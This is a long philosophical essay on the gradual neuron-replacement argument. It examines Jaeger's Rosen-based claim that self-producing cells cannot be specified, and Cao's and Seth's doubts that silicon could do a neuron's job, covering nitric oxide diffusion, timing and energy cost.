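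Surgeons have replaced neurons in people with Parkinson's disease, who lose cells that supply dopamine to a region called the putamen. Two trials reported results in 2025. Viviane Tabar and colleagues gave 12 patients dopamine neurons grown from embryonic stem cells and followed them for 18 months. Brain scans suggested that the cells had survived and were making dopamine, and the patients who received the higher dose improved by about 23 points on a 132-point scale of movement problems. In Japan, Nobukatsu Sawamoto and colleagues used cells grown from reprogrammed adult cells, and four of the six patients whose movement they assessed had improved after two years. Neither trial had a control group, which matters because fetal tissue had disappointing results in two earlier trials that compared it with sham surgery. Some patients in those earlier trials also developed uncontrollable movements.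 But transplanted neurons can last for decades, as in one patient who died 24 years after receiving fetal neurons and still had a dense network of their fibres in the putamen.

These grafts restore a supply of dopamine but not everything the lost neurons did. The original cells had their bodies in the midbrain, where they received information about rewards and movements, and sent long axons to the putamen. Surgeons put the new cells directly into the putamen, where they lack most of those inputs. Neither trial examined whether the new cells signal unexpected rewards, as healthy dopamine neurons do. The patients remained conscious, but the surgeons had replaced only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and had used living cells to do so.

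The grafts have preserved a wider range of functions than any electronic device, and they needed almost no specification. Falkner's team did not specify which connections the new cells should make or which patterns they should respond to. The cells grew, connected to suitable partners and adjusted to the activity around them. A chip would need either the finished result of this process, which differs for every neuron, or rules for carrying it out from the start.

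## Whether a self-producing cell escapes any fixed description

Jaeger's strongest objection is that no fixed set of rules for a chip could be enough, because a living cell keeps remaking the rules it follows. He takes this argument from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who built on Rosen's work.

### Rosen's three maps

Rosen borrowed two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. The material cause of a loaf is the dough, and its efficient cause is the baker. Likewise, if b = f(a), we can answer "why b?" with "because of a", the material cause, or "because of f", the efficient cause. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) explains that Rosen thought biology differs from physics when we go on to ask "why f?" A physicist can only answer that f is a law of nature, whereas a biologist can answer that the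 organism made it. In a cell, for example, f includes the enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and the cell makes its own enzymes.

Rosen's model of an organism has three maps, or functions:

- Metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into products B, so f(A) = B.
- Repair, Φ, uses the products to make new f, so Φ(B) = f.
- Replication, β, uses f to make new Φ, so β(f) = Φ.

Something then has to make β, something else has to make that, and so on forever. Rosen stopped this regress by having B act as β, so that B(f) = Φ. The system now produces all its own efficient causes, although its food and energy still come from outside. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation" and considered it the defining property of life. It is a form of organisational closure, an idea with a long history. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) quote Kant's description of an organism as something whose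 parts produce one another.

B can do the job of β only if B and f together allow just one possible Φ. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) calls this uniqueness a further condition that Rosen placed on closure, and calls it puzzling that he never worked through an example in chemical notation. A numerical example is easy to make with a clock face that has five hours, 0 to 4, so that 4 + 3 = 2. Metabolism adds a number k to the food to give the product, and repair adds a number m to the product to give k. If the food is 1 and k is 3, the product is 4. Then m must be 4, the only number that gives 3 when added to 4 on this clock. If m is lost, the product and k determine it again, and if k is lost, the product and m determine it. This system satisfies Rosen's equations and his uniqueness condition, but it is not alive, and anyone can calculate everything about it.

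### Round Hofmeyr's cell

Biochemists have had trouble matching Rosen's maps to real cells. In *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell* (2021), Hofmeyr replaces the maps with three kinds of efficient cause that biochemists already know. Jaeger uses a simplified version of the diagram.

A cell takes in amino acids, and its enzymes (in a broad sense that includes ribosomes) join them into chains called polypeptides. A new chain must fold into the right shape before it can function. Most chains fold by themselves, but only if the fluid around them has the right acidity, salts and other molecules. The cell's interior therefore acts as the efficient cause of folding. Some of the folded proteins become enzymes, which make more chains. Others become transporters in the outer membrane, which move ions and other chemicals in or out and so keep the interior in the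 state that folding requires.

| Process | What changes | Efficient cause | Where the cause comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | amino acids become chains | enzymes | folding |
| Folding | chains become working proteins | the cell's interior | transport |
| Transport | ions and other chemicals enter or leave | transporters | folding |

These processes build one another, so if any of them stops for long, the others stop too. Jaeger distinguishes this from ordinary feedback, which only regulates processes that already exist, as a thermostat controls a boiler.

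Hofmeyr also includes a third Aristotelian cause, the formal cause, which is the pattern that determines what something becomes. In a cell, the sequence of a gene is a formal cause because it determines the order of amino acids in a chain. According to Hofmeyr, including the formal cause stops the regress that arises in other models of this kind.

### From closure to an undefined set of states

Jaeger's argument from this diagram has four steps:

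1. A living cell is closed, because its own processes produce everything that drives them.
2. This closure is impredicative, which means that the processes are defined in terms of one another.
3. It is therefore impossible to define the cell's set of possible states precisely in advance.
4. It is therefore impossible to specify the cell's behaviour, and hence its functions, completely.

If this is right, cells lack the definite sets of states that Chalmers's definition requires. Jaeger supports the argument by saying that Rosen "proved mathematically" that living systems and machines belong to different categories. In the next sentence he calls this result "Rosen's conjecture", a term for an unproved claim. Mossio and Stewart had used that name in 2007 because they considered the matter unsettled. Others still rely on the result, and Bishop and Nasuto (2026) treat it as proved in *From Maps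 to Metabolism*.

The claim that cells are closed is reasonable, but it does not follow from Rosen's mathematics. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) describes closure as a hypothesis that biologists have to test on particular systems. Neurons may not be completely closed. In 2016 Kazuhide Hayakawa and colleagues reported that astrocytes in mice passed mitochondria to neurons damaged by a stroke, so a neuron can receive some of its machinery from another cell. Jaeger could reply that the closed system is the whole brain or body.

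### The biggest fish in the pond

Jaeger illustrates impredicativity with the phrase "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out one fish by referring to all the fish in the pond, including that one. He says this circularity is harmless, and that the circularity in a cell is harmless too.

However, the example doesn't support his third step. We can find the biggest fish by catching and measuring them all, because the set of fish is already definite. Defining the biggest fish by reference to that set doesn't make the set vague. Henri Poincaré objected to impredicative definitions in 1906 because he worried about collections that a new definition could enlarge. To use a similar objection, Jaeger would have to show that a cell's possible states form such a collection, and the circle in the diagram is not enough to show that.

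Things defined in terms of one another can also be definite. Suppose x is half of y, and y is three more than x. Neither definition gives a number by itself, but together they imply that x is 3 and y is 6. Other circular definitions leave the values open. If x equals y and y equals x, for example, any number satisfies both. Whether a circular definition leaves something undetermined depends on the particular equations.

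Mossio and colleagues argue that Rosen's system is not impredicative in the technical sense. An impredicative definition refers to a whole collection that contains the thing being defined. Rosen's three maps refer to one another, but none is defined by reference to a collection of all such maps. Even if they were, they might still be computable. The logician Jean-Yves Girard's System F has impredicative definitions, yet every function it defines is computable, and computer scientists have based programming languages on it. The psychologists Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey once argued that closed systems are not computable because they are impredicative, but in 2008 they wrote that they had found "no necessary connection" between the two.

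Jaeger also supports his third step with what he calls the "starting problem". All of a cell's processes depend on one another, so they have to start together. This makes it hard to explain how life began, but it doesn't make the future of an existing cell indefinite. The stones of an arch also hold one another up, so builders need scaffolding until the last one is in place, but an engineer can still calculate the forces in the finished arch. Every neuron inherited working enzymes, a membrane and a suitable interior from the cell that divided to produce it, and a specification can include these in its starting state.

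### Rosen's proof and its critics

Rosen's own proof does not depend on this reasoning about definitions. Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstructed it from his book *Life Itself* (1991). It aims to show that a closed system cannot be "state-space-based". A system is state-space-based if some set of measurable quantities, taken at one time, completely determines its later behaviour, or at least the probabilities. This is close to what Chalmers's definition requires, so a sound proof would be a serious problem for the replacement argument. The proof goes roughly as follows:

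1. Suppose that a closed system is a machine. Then it consists of separate parts, and each function belongs to a part of its own.
2. In the version of the model that Rosen used here, f has two functions, since it turns A into B and also makes Φ. So f must consist of two parts.
3. The system has to make both parts of f, so Φ must have two parts as well.
4. The system then has to make both parts of Φ, which requires more parts, and so on forever.
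5. No machine has infinitely many parts, so the closed system is not a machine.

Chu and Ho reject the assumption that each function of a machine belongs to a part of its own. A car's engine, for instance, turns the wheels and charges the battery, but we can't divide it into one piece that only does the first and another that only does the second. Their own example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. They imagine two otherwise identical regions of the grid, one containing a working machine and the other blank. If the machine is in the other region instead, a square that used to help carry out a function no longer does so. The square is the same kind of thing as before, but what it contributes depends on the squares around it. If machines can have functions like this, step 2 fails.

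The mathematical biologist A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, called this criticism "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007) answer his three reasons in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*. Louie said a proved theorem cannot have a counterexample. They replied that a correct counterexample would show the proof was wrong, and that in any case they had only examined one of Rosen's own examples of a machine. Louie also said their definition of a mechanism was too strong, but they never used the part he disputed. Finally, he said they had drawn the closed system incorrectly. They replied that the drawing matched one of Rosen's and that their argument did not depend on its details.

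These answers are convincing, though Chu and Ho admitted that their criticism was not a formal proof. They gave a more rigorous version in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), which examines Rosen's assumption that taking a mechanism apart is the exact reverse of putting it together. Using precise definitions of both procedures, they argue that this is never true of a finite system. If they are right, Rosen's definition of a mechanism excludes ordinary computers as well as cells, so it can't tell us how the two differ.

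In *Topology and Life Redux*, Louie and Kercel (2007) defend Rosen and state his result more carefully. They call a system complex if it has at least one model that no computer can simulate, and say that closed systems are complex in this sense. But a system with an uncomputable model can also have a complete, computable rule. Palessandro's machine, for example, has a fixed rule, but no program can list exactly the bits it will never copy. The replacement argument requires only one adequate description of a cell, so other descriptions can be uncomputable.

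### Programs that write one another

Mossio and colleagues criticised Rosen's proof and also showed how to compute a solution to his equations. They used the lambda calculus, a notation in which anything can act as a function or as the thing a function acts on, as Rosen requires of B. The lambda calculus can compute exactly what a Turing machine or an ordinary computer with unlimited memory can.

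Writing f A for f(A), Rosen's equations are f A = B, Φ B = f and B f = Φ. Replacing Φ and B with their definitions leaves one equation:

f = ((f A) f) (f A).

Here f appears on both sides, but the equation can still be solved. The equation x = cos x is also circular, and it can be solved by repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians until the display settles at about 0.739. The lambda calculus has a general method for solving equations that define something in terms of itself. Applied to Rosen's equation, it gives three programs, each of which outputs the next. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming".

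These programs can go on writing one another forever. That may partly explain the disagreement, because Rosen counted a process as simulable only if a computer could finish the calculation and stop. His theorem might be correct by this standard, but we would learn little about life from it. Engineers can completely specify the program that runs a website, even though it isn't meant to stop either.

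Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues returned to the dispute a year later in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (2010). They consider it uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, but say there has been confusion about how Rosen's logic achieves this. They examine the mathematical arguments and try to clarify the conditions for closure. Those conditions matter because the lambda-calculus solution does not impose Rosen's uniqueness requirement, so a defender of Rosen could say it solves an easier problem. But the five-hour clock meets the requirement and is also computable.

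A chemical example is more persuasive than either. In 2010 Gabriel Piedrafita, María Luz Cárdenas, Athel Cornish-Bowden and colleagues simulated three interlocking cycles of reactions that produced all their own catalysts. The catalysts continually broke down, but the system replaced them and settled into a steady state. If the researchers removed one catalyst completely, the system made it again and recovered. If they started with too little catalyst, everything stopped. The state of this system is a short list of concentrations, and fixed equations determine how they change. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues, 2013) presents such a simulation as an implementation of Rosen's kind of system. Closure is therefore compatible with a definite set of states, at least in this simple case.

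Hofmeyr's own work also makes it harder to claim that closure escapes formal description. In an account of one project, Hofmeyr describes a formal language in which a system can write its own production rules and so be closed to efficient causation. In *Rosen's (M,R) System as an X-Machine*, Palmer, Williams and Gatherer (2016) translated Rosen's model into an X-machine, which is like a finite-state machine but has a memory and can apply a function at each change of state. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) showed that an extended version of Hofmeyr's model is equivalent to a set of X-machines that communicate with one another, but they still conclude that life goes beyond ordinary computation. An X-machine can do that only if some of its functions are already uncomputable, so a cell modelled this way would need at least one uncomputable chemical step, and nobody has found one.

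A computer running such a program does not thereby produce itself. Rosen distinguished a simulation from a model whose causes are organised like those of the original. Mossio and colleagues agree with him that a computer cannot be a model of a cell in this sense, because no program builds the processor that runs it. Jaeger similarly says that computers keep hardware and software separate but cells do not. He is right about this difference, but it does not show that a cell's behaviour cannot be computed. A candle flame keeps itself burning and has no software, yet engineers simulate flames on ordinary computers.

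### Today's enzymes make tomorrow's

Rosen's diagrams leave out time, and much of the circularity disappears when we add it. A cell's current enzymes make the chains that fold into its later enzymes, not themselves, and they do so in an interior that earlier transporters maintained. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, argues that adding time to Rosen's model invalidates Rosen's argument for uncomputability. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, similarly say that time turns the apparent paradoxes of self-reference into processes. Jaeger himself illustrates self-production with an upward spiral, in which each stage depends on earlier ones, and Chalmers's dependency rules have the same form.

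Abramsky and colleagues still want better ways to model systems that change their own rules, and perhaps the rules for changing those rules. Jaeger acknowledges that some programs rewrite their own instructions, but objects that they do this according to fixed rules from outside. The same seems to be true of cells. A cell can make new enzymes, which change the reactions that take place in it, but it can't change the physics that governs those reactions, such as the charge of an electron or how atoms form bonds.

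Jaeger says his account is compatible with all known physical laws. He says these laws constrain the relations between a cell's processes but do not determine them, because the relations depend on history and context. This could mean two things.

He may mean that we can't deduce from the laws alone which molecules a particular cell contains. This is true, but it is also true of planks and computers. The laws of physics don't imply that a particular plank has a scratch on it. A specification can account for a cell's history by including the arrangement of molecules that the history produced, and for its context by including inputs.

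Alternatively, he may mean that two cells with the same arrangement of molecules and the same surroundings could differ in what they are likely to do next. That would make a fixed specification impossible, but it would also mean that known physics is wrong or incomplete inside cells. Jaeger rejects any special life-giving force, and nothing in Hofmeyr's diagram suggests such a gap in physics. So the claim that would defeat the replacement argument goes beyond the biology Jaeger uses to support it.

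He could reply that a cell sometimes makes a molecule that has never existed before and that nobody could have included in a list of possible states. But physicists describe a region by the particles in it, and a new protein is a new arrangement of familiar atoms. Similarly, a chess game can reach a position that no one has ever seen, although the board and pieces always allowed it. Physicists can also describe regions that particles enter and leave, so they can describe a cell that takes in food and releases waste.

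In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger and several colleagues give a different argument. They say that an organism has to work out which features of its surroundings matter before it can apply any rule to them, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. They may be right that no list of explicit reasons explains what an organism attends to. But a specification of a neuron only has to state how the cell responds to what reaches it, and the cell's molecules may follow fixed laws even if no rule stated in terms of reasons describes the whole animal.

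### How many states a cell can have

Physics also limits how many different states a cell can be in. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein, who worked on the thermodynamics of black holes, proposed that a region of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For the cell body of a neuron 20 micrometres across, with E including the energy equivalent of its mass, the limit is about 10²⁷ bits. This covers every state that any measurement could distinguish, including states in which the cell has become a ball of hot gas. At body temperature, the disorder of liquid water amounts to about 12 bits per molecule. A cell body of this size contains roughly 10¹⁴ water molecules, so about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to pick out one of its ordinary microscopic states.

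A neuron lives for a limited time, and its surroundings can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states. At any fixed level of precision, a finite table could therefore in principle give the probability of each response to each history of inputs. Every finite table is computable, because a program can simply contain the table. No finite table can list which programs halt, because there are infinitely many programs.

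But nobody could build such a table. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses, each of which either receives a spike or does not in each millisecond. A single second then has 2 to the power of ten million possible input histories, a number with about three million digits. An engineer needs a rule far shorter than the table, and Bekenstein's limit does not guarantee that one exists. The limit also doesn't show which of the cell's microscopic differences affect anything outside it.

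### Uncomputable, unpredictable and unspecifiable

Jaeger moves from claiming that a cell "will always surprise us" to claiming that its states are impossible to define. These are different claims, and neither is the same as saying that a cell is uncomputable.

| Description | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | we cannot work out in advance what will happen | the weather on a particular day next year |
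| Uncomputable | no program gives the right answer in every case | whether an arbitrary program will ever halt |
| Unspecifiable | no states and rules determine what would happen, even as probabilities | no agreed example |

Something can follow a simple rule and still be unpredictable, because tiny differences grow or because the calculation takes too long. It can also be definite but uncomputable. For example, every program either halts or doesn't, but no program can determine which for all of them. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, and the probability that any program could generate an endless random sequence of such decay times is zero. Yet physicists can specify the atom's tendency to decay with one number, its half-life.

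Jaeger's comparison of Rosen's result to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems also fails to show that cells are unspecifiable. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and a mechanical list of axioms leaves some true statements unproved. The rules of such a system are still completely explicit. If cells were like this, we might be able to state all their rules but not deduce some of the consequences, and a chip could still follow the same rules.

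Many people who think computers can simulate cells rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis. According to the original thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following definite instructions. The physical version is the much stronger claim that, as Louie and Kercel put it, every physically realisable process has a Turing machine that completely describes it. Since nature seems to involve chance, a careful version would be that a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of a process's possible outcomes as accurately as we like.

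Rosen rejected the physical thesis, and Mossio and colleagues agree with him. They suspect that a full model of life may be uncomputable for reasons other than closure, though they acknowledge that they have no formal argument for this. One possible reason is chaos, in which small rounding errors can make a digital simulation diverge from the system it models. Another is the behaviour of matter at critical points, where influences spread across every scale at once. Giuseppe Longo, one of these colleagues, later wrote *No entailing laws* with Kauffman, whose views Jaeger cites. Longo doubts that life is computable, even though he helped to show that closure does not make it uncomputable.

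Mathematics gives some reason for caution about the physical thesis. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found computable starting conditions for which the standard wave equation has an uncomputable solution. Later work showed that the problem disappears if one measures waves in a more physically realistic way. Even in the original example, the equation fully specifies the wave, although no computer can calculate it.

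If the physical thesis is true, a cell has a computable description, and Jaeger's claim that a complete description is impossible in principle is false. It would not follow that we could find the description, that a chip could run it quickly enough or that the result would be conscious. If the thesis is false, there is some physical process that no digital computer can simulate, but it might not occur in neurons or might not affect what they do. Even if it does affect them, a non-digital device might still reproduce it, and Chalmers allows for neurons that no computer can simulate.

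A weaker version of Jaeger's objection remains. The laws governing a cell's atoms stay fixed while it rebuilds itself, but biologists and engineers usually describe cells in terms of enzymes, channels and synapses, and rules at that level may stop working when the cell changes what it is made of. In the worst case, the only reliable description would include every molecule. The simulations of the minimal bacterium suggest that not every cell requires so much detail. That cell makes its own enzymes and transporters, yet the 2026 model closely matched the length of its cell cycle without tracking individual atoms. However, the test covered one cycle of a very simple cell under good conditions, and a neuron may have to keep working for 80 years.

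## Whether anything but a living cell could meet the specification

The replacement argument's second premise is that some artificial part can fill the role described by a complete specification of a neuron. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts this, and a more detailed specification would strengthen her doubt, because each new requirement may exclude another material.

People who say that silicon cannot do a neuron's job may mean any of three things:

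- The laws of nature prevent silicon from doing the job at any size.
- Silicon could do the job, but not in a neuron's space and at a neuron's speed.
- Silicon could do the job, but only by using far more energy.

Only the first would make the premise false of silicon whatever engineers did.

### From function to material

In 1967 Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological properties. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, replies that this was an empirical bet, and that its odds have worsened as neuroscientists have learned how much a brain does. Many materials can do a simple job such as pulling a cork, but every further requirement narrows the choice. Cao's example is a green brain. A brain's pinkish-grey colour is not one of its functions, but probably no set of green materials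 could do everything a brain does. The laws of nature may therefore rule out a green brain, and they may rule out a silicon one in the same way.

Cao thinks the demands on a neuron are unusually strict because its signalling evolved from its metabolism. ATP is the cell's main fuel, but neurons and astrocytes also release it as a signal. Outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which makes many neurons less active and builds up while we are awake. A substitute for ATP would have to power the cell, fit the receptors and break down into something with adenosine's effects. Even a close chemical relative might fail, since Cao notes that guanosine's effects on neurons only partly overlap with adenosine's. Dopamine also has several functions. It helps to control movement, learning from rewards and blood flow in the cortex, and some patients who take drugs to replace it develop a gambling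 problem.

The philosopher William Wimsatt introduced the term "generative entrenchment" in 1986 for cases where many features of an organism come to depend on an earlier one. Changing the earlier feature then does damage in many places, so evolution tends to keep it, even if it began as an accident. Seth, who takes up Cao's argument, says such dependencies probably rule out silicon.

But an alternative can be workable even when entrenchment makes it hard to change one thing while everything else stays the same. Track width is entrenched because every engine and wagon depends on it, yet in 1886 railways in the southern United States changed the width of about 11,500 miles of track in two days, after preparing the rolling stock. Evolution can't do this, because each generation has to survive. The surgeon in the replacement argument also changes one part at a time, but can fit adapters between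 new parts and old ones.

Seth mentions another example, from engineering. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure programmable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving circuits on chips in fridges set to different temperatures. Selection had evidently used whatever properties the material had, much as Cao says it did in brains. Yet one of the tasks was telling two tones apart, which an ordinary circuit can easily do. So a device may depend on the quirks of its material even when its task can be done without them.

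Cao accepts that different materials can share a narrow ability under restricted conditions, but she doubts that another material could do everything a brain does. She does not dispute the principle of organisational invariance, which says that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. That principle could be true even if only brain tissue can have a brain's organisation.

### A gas that crosses membranes

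Nitric oxide is one of Cao's examples. Neurons make this gas with an enzyme that calcium activates, often after glutamate has opened NMDA receptors nearby. The gas passes through membranes, so neurons cannot store it in vesicles, and it spreads in every direction from where they make it. Inside other cells it binds to a protein that starts further reactions, which can change the strength of synapses, alter how readily a cell fires and widen blood vessels.

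A silicon neuron would therefore have to detect the gas in what Seth calls an infeasible number of places. How many depends partly on how far the gas spreads. A rough measure of its reach is

L = √(D × T),

where D describes how fast it spreads (about 2,200 square micrometres per second in brain tissue) and T is the average time before something destroys a molecule of it. Estimates of T range from about a hundredth of a second to about a second. Mouse cortex has roughly one synapse per cubic micrometre, which gives these figures:

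| Average lifetime of the gas | Reach | Synapses within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 5 micrometres | about 430 |
| 0.1 seconds | 15 micrometres | about 14,000 |
| 1 second | 47 micrometres | about 430,000 |

The gas thins out as it spreads, so the amount from one synapse may affect only its closest neighbours. When many synapses are active, their output adds up.

One sensor on the chip could serve several neighbouring synapses, because the concentration of a spreading gas is similar at nearby points, except right beside a source. A large human cortical neuron has about 15 millimetres of dendrite, so one sensor every five micrometres would mean 3,000 sensors. No law of nature rules this out, but the carbon-fibre electrodes physiologists use to measure nitric oxide are usually between five and 30 micrometres thick, and many dendrites are only about one micrometre thick. The cell's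 own sensor is a single protein. An engineer could attach that protein to the chip, but then part of the replacement would be biological.

The chip would also have to break down nitric oxide, which living tissue and blood do but silicon does not. If the chip released the right amount but removed none, too much would reach the cells around it.

Even an engineer who simulates a neuron's physics has to list what crosses its boundary, and Cao cites Wimsatt's warning against assuming that only these crossings matter. A cell's membrane is hardly a boundary for nitric oxide. The gas can enter or leave anywhere, so a list of terminals at the synapses would miss most of the places where it acts.

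### When the neighbours are chips too

Chalmers's digital links between neighbouring chips make most of this chemical equipment temporary, leaving it only at the edge of a group of chips. This works well for a synapse that joins one cell to another. But if chips A and B both lie near a living cell, C, then A still has to release nitric oxide for C, even though it can send B a digital message instead.

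The edge of the group is therefore a layer as thick as the gas's reach, and how much equipment the surgeon can remove depends on the order of the operations. The longest reach in the table is 47 micrometres. If the surgeon replaces all the cells in a cube of cortex one millimetre across, about a quarter of the cube lies within that distance of the living tissue outside. Chips in the other three-quarters could stop releasing the gas, unless blood vessels inside the cube still needed it.

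If the surgeon instead replaces neurons at random, almost every chip has to keep its equipment until near the end. In mouse cortex, a sphere with this radius contains the cell bodies of about 43 neurons. When 90 per cent of neurons have been replaced, the chance that all 43 have been replaced is about 1 per cent.

As with neuropeptides, chips that no longer release nitric oxide still have to imitate its effects on one another. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) stipulates that the procedure digitally replaces both the neurons and the connections between them. The replacement connections could include a program that receives the amount of gas each neuron would have made, calculates how it would have spread, and sends each chip the amount that would have reached it. Diffusion follows a simple equation, so the program could need fairly little computing power. Dividing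 a whole brain into cubes five micrometres wide gives about ten trillion cubes. Updating them 500 times a second, with ten operations per update, takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a few per cent of what the fastest supercomputers can do.

The surgeon could also replace a signal before replacing any cells, since the steps in Chalmers's series don't have to be whole cells. Researchers have used light in place of glutamate in a worm's reflex. If every cell that used nitric oxide switched to another messenger that a chip could handle more easily, the first chip would not need the gas. Nobody knows how to do this in a human brain, and the new messenger would have to reproduce all the gas's effects. But the possibility is a reason to doubt that a diffusing signal makes gradual replacement impossible in principle.

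### Small spaces and real time

Ned Block raised a related problem in an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, which Godfrey-Smith quotes. Neurotransmitters seep slowly into the fluid between cells, and many kinds of molecules pass through gap junctions. Block said such mechanisms may be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space". He then set the problem aside and granted that Chalmers's scenario was possible.

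The small space matters less because the calculations can take place elsewhere. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* considers replacing each neuron with a tiny device that only communicates. Chalmers similarly allows components outside the head, with radio links to the body. A computer 50 kilometres away, connected by optical fibre, would add only about half a millisecond to each exchange. If neurons fire once a second on average, and 37 bits identify the neuron that fired, reporting every spike in a human brain takes about three trillion bits a second, which a single optical fibre can carry. The devices would still need room for their chemical sensors and supplies, which have to stay in the brain.

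Chalmers also argues that a shortage of room shouldn't matter to his principle of organisational invariance. He says that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if organisation determined experience only in those systems. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it doesn't establish that gradual replacement is possible between a human brain and a silicon one.

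Speed is harder to set aside. Cao points out that behaviour depends partly on timing. Someone who closes a hand an hour after the ball has passed has not caught it. Chalmers's definition of organisation specifies the order of states but not their duration, so a complete artificial brain could perhaps run slowly in an equally slow simulated world. But Joe, Chalmers's half-replaced basketball fan, still has living neurons. Chips have to keep up with living tissue for as long as any remains, and the argument about fading experience depends on these intermediate cases.

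### The cost in energy

Cao doubts that anyone could simulate large numbers of molecules for long enough, given how much computing it takes to follow one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. The latest model of the minimal bacterium is less detailed, but it still takes about 300 hours of processor time to simulate each 105-minute cell cycle. Simulating one bacterium in real time would therefore take about 170 graphics chips, if they could share the work perfectly. A neuron's cell body has 125,000 times the volume, so it would need 21 million. At 400 watts each, these chips would use the output of eight or nine large nuclear reactors.

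The table extends this to 86 billion neurons and compares it with parts that do less:

| Parts | Approximate power for 86 billion |
|---|---|
| Living neurons, with the rest of the brain | 17 watts |
| Analogue circuits that match a neuron's response to injected current | 12 kilowatts |
| Digital networks with 8,000 parameters each that predict a neuron's spikes | 1 megawatt |
| Digital simulations of the molecules in each cell body | 7 × 10²⁰ watts |

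The second row scales up the power that Abu-Hassan, Nogaret and colleagues reported for their circuits. The third assumes that a network performs two operations per parameter every millisecond, on current AI chips at their best efficiency. Neither the circuits nor the network can handle the chemistry or learn as a neuron does. The last row ignores dendrites and axons, but still comes to over 4,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

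Better chips and shortcuts could greatly reduce the last figure, but probably not to a level humanity could manage soon. *Is the mind a program?* also concludes that an ordinary computer confined to the Earth could simulate a brain only at a level well above its molecules. Whether the computing demand is an inconvenience or a barrier therefore depends almost entirely on how much molecular detail the specification includes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), Cao calls biochemistry "free" for the brain, because molecules interact without anyone calculating the result. She also thinks that a model containing only the dynamics that matter for some set of tasks might need little computation, but that nobody has a principled way to identify those dynamics.

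Some philosophers think that energy undermines substrate independence more directly. Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that real information processing needs energy, and that how much it needs depends on the material. Thinking might be a kind of computation and still be feasible only in brains. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, develops this idea. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that

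- people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and
- accounts for all the abilities that researchers have observed in the system.

Current artificial neural networks meet the first condition, but they leave out the chemistry and so fail the second. A description of every molecule might meet the second condition but not the first.

Chirimuuta argues that evolution would not have produced a brain that meets both conditions. If you send messages with your forearm and allow only two positions, each gesture carries one bit, and you could send the same code with a lamp. If you use many angles, each gesture carries more information, but the code now depends on how an arm moves. Signalling takes a lot of an animal's energy, so evolution should have favoured brains that use the particular properties of cells over brains that spend energy to stop those properties from affecting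 the signal. Computers do spend energy this way, for instance by running fans so that heat does not disturb the calculations.

This is a good reason to expect that copying a brain in another material will take a lot of energy, but it doesn't tell us how much. Chirimuuta acknowledges this and suggests that researchers estimate whether the copy would merely need more energy than we can supply today or would need an amount on a cosmic scale. In *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (2026), she goes further, saying that energy efficiency already rules out medium independence in the brain. That is true only if medium independence requires a copy that runs on a practical amount of energy. A part that does everything a neuron does would still meet the specification, even if it used far more energy.

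The argument also doesn't exclude a material with useful properties of its own. Analogue circuits use the physics of silicon, much as neurons use the physics of cells, and by the figures above they need far less power than digital networks. They would still use about 700 times as much power as the brain, or twelve kilowatts. Inside a skull, that would warm the brain by about two degrees a second, so parts that inefficient could not work there. Outside the skull, the same inefficiency would make them expensive to run.

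### Parts made from other chemicals

Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, writes that only another biological neuron could seamlessly replace a biological neuron, "and ideally, the same one". The last phrase makes the standard too strict, because no two neurons are identical and a rule that excludes every difference would also exclude other neurons. If small differences are acceptable, as they seem to be when transplanted neurons join a mouse's visual cortex, we need to know which differences matter before ruling out a chip. Seth also says that replacing neurons whose spikes clear metabolic waste would require a silicon metabolism, but a chip only has to fire when the neuron would have fired.

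Several critics of the replacement argument leave room for materials other than those in our cells. Seth does not rule out consciousness in analogue, neuromorphic or synthetic biological systems. Jaeger says that organisms differ from machines in how they are organised, not in what they are made of. Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial candidate for consciousness might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as animals, though its hardware would have to be more like theirs than today's computers are. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes his view this way: material matters in practice, if not in principle, because important functional details depend on it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that even someone who insists on carbon can accept many carbon-based systems, including artificial ones.

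Carbon has practical advantages over silicon. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions that carbon forms stronger bonds and that it forms gases when it oxidises. An animal can breathe out carbon dioxide, but silicon dioxide is a solid, the main ingredient of sand.

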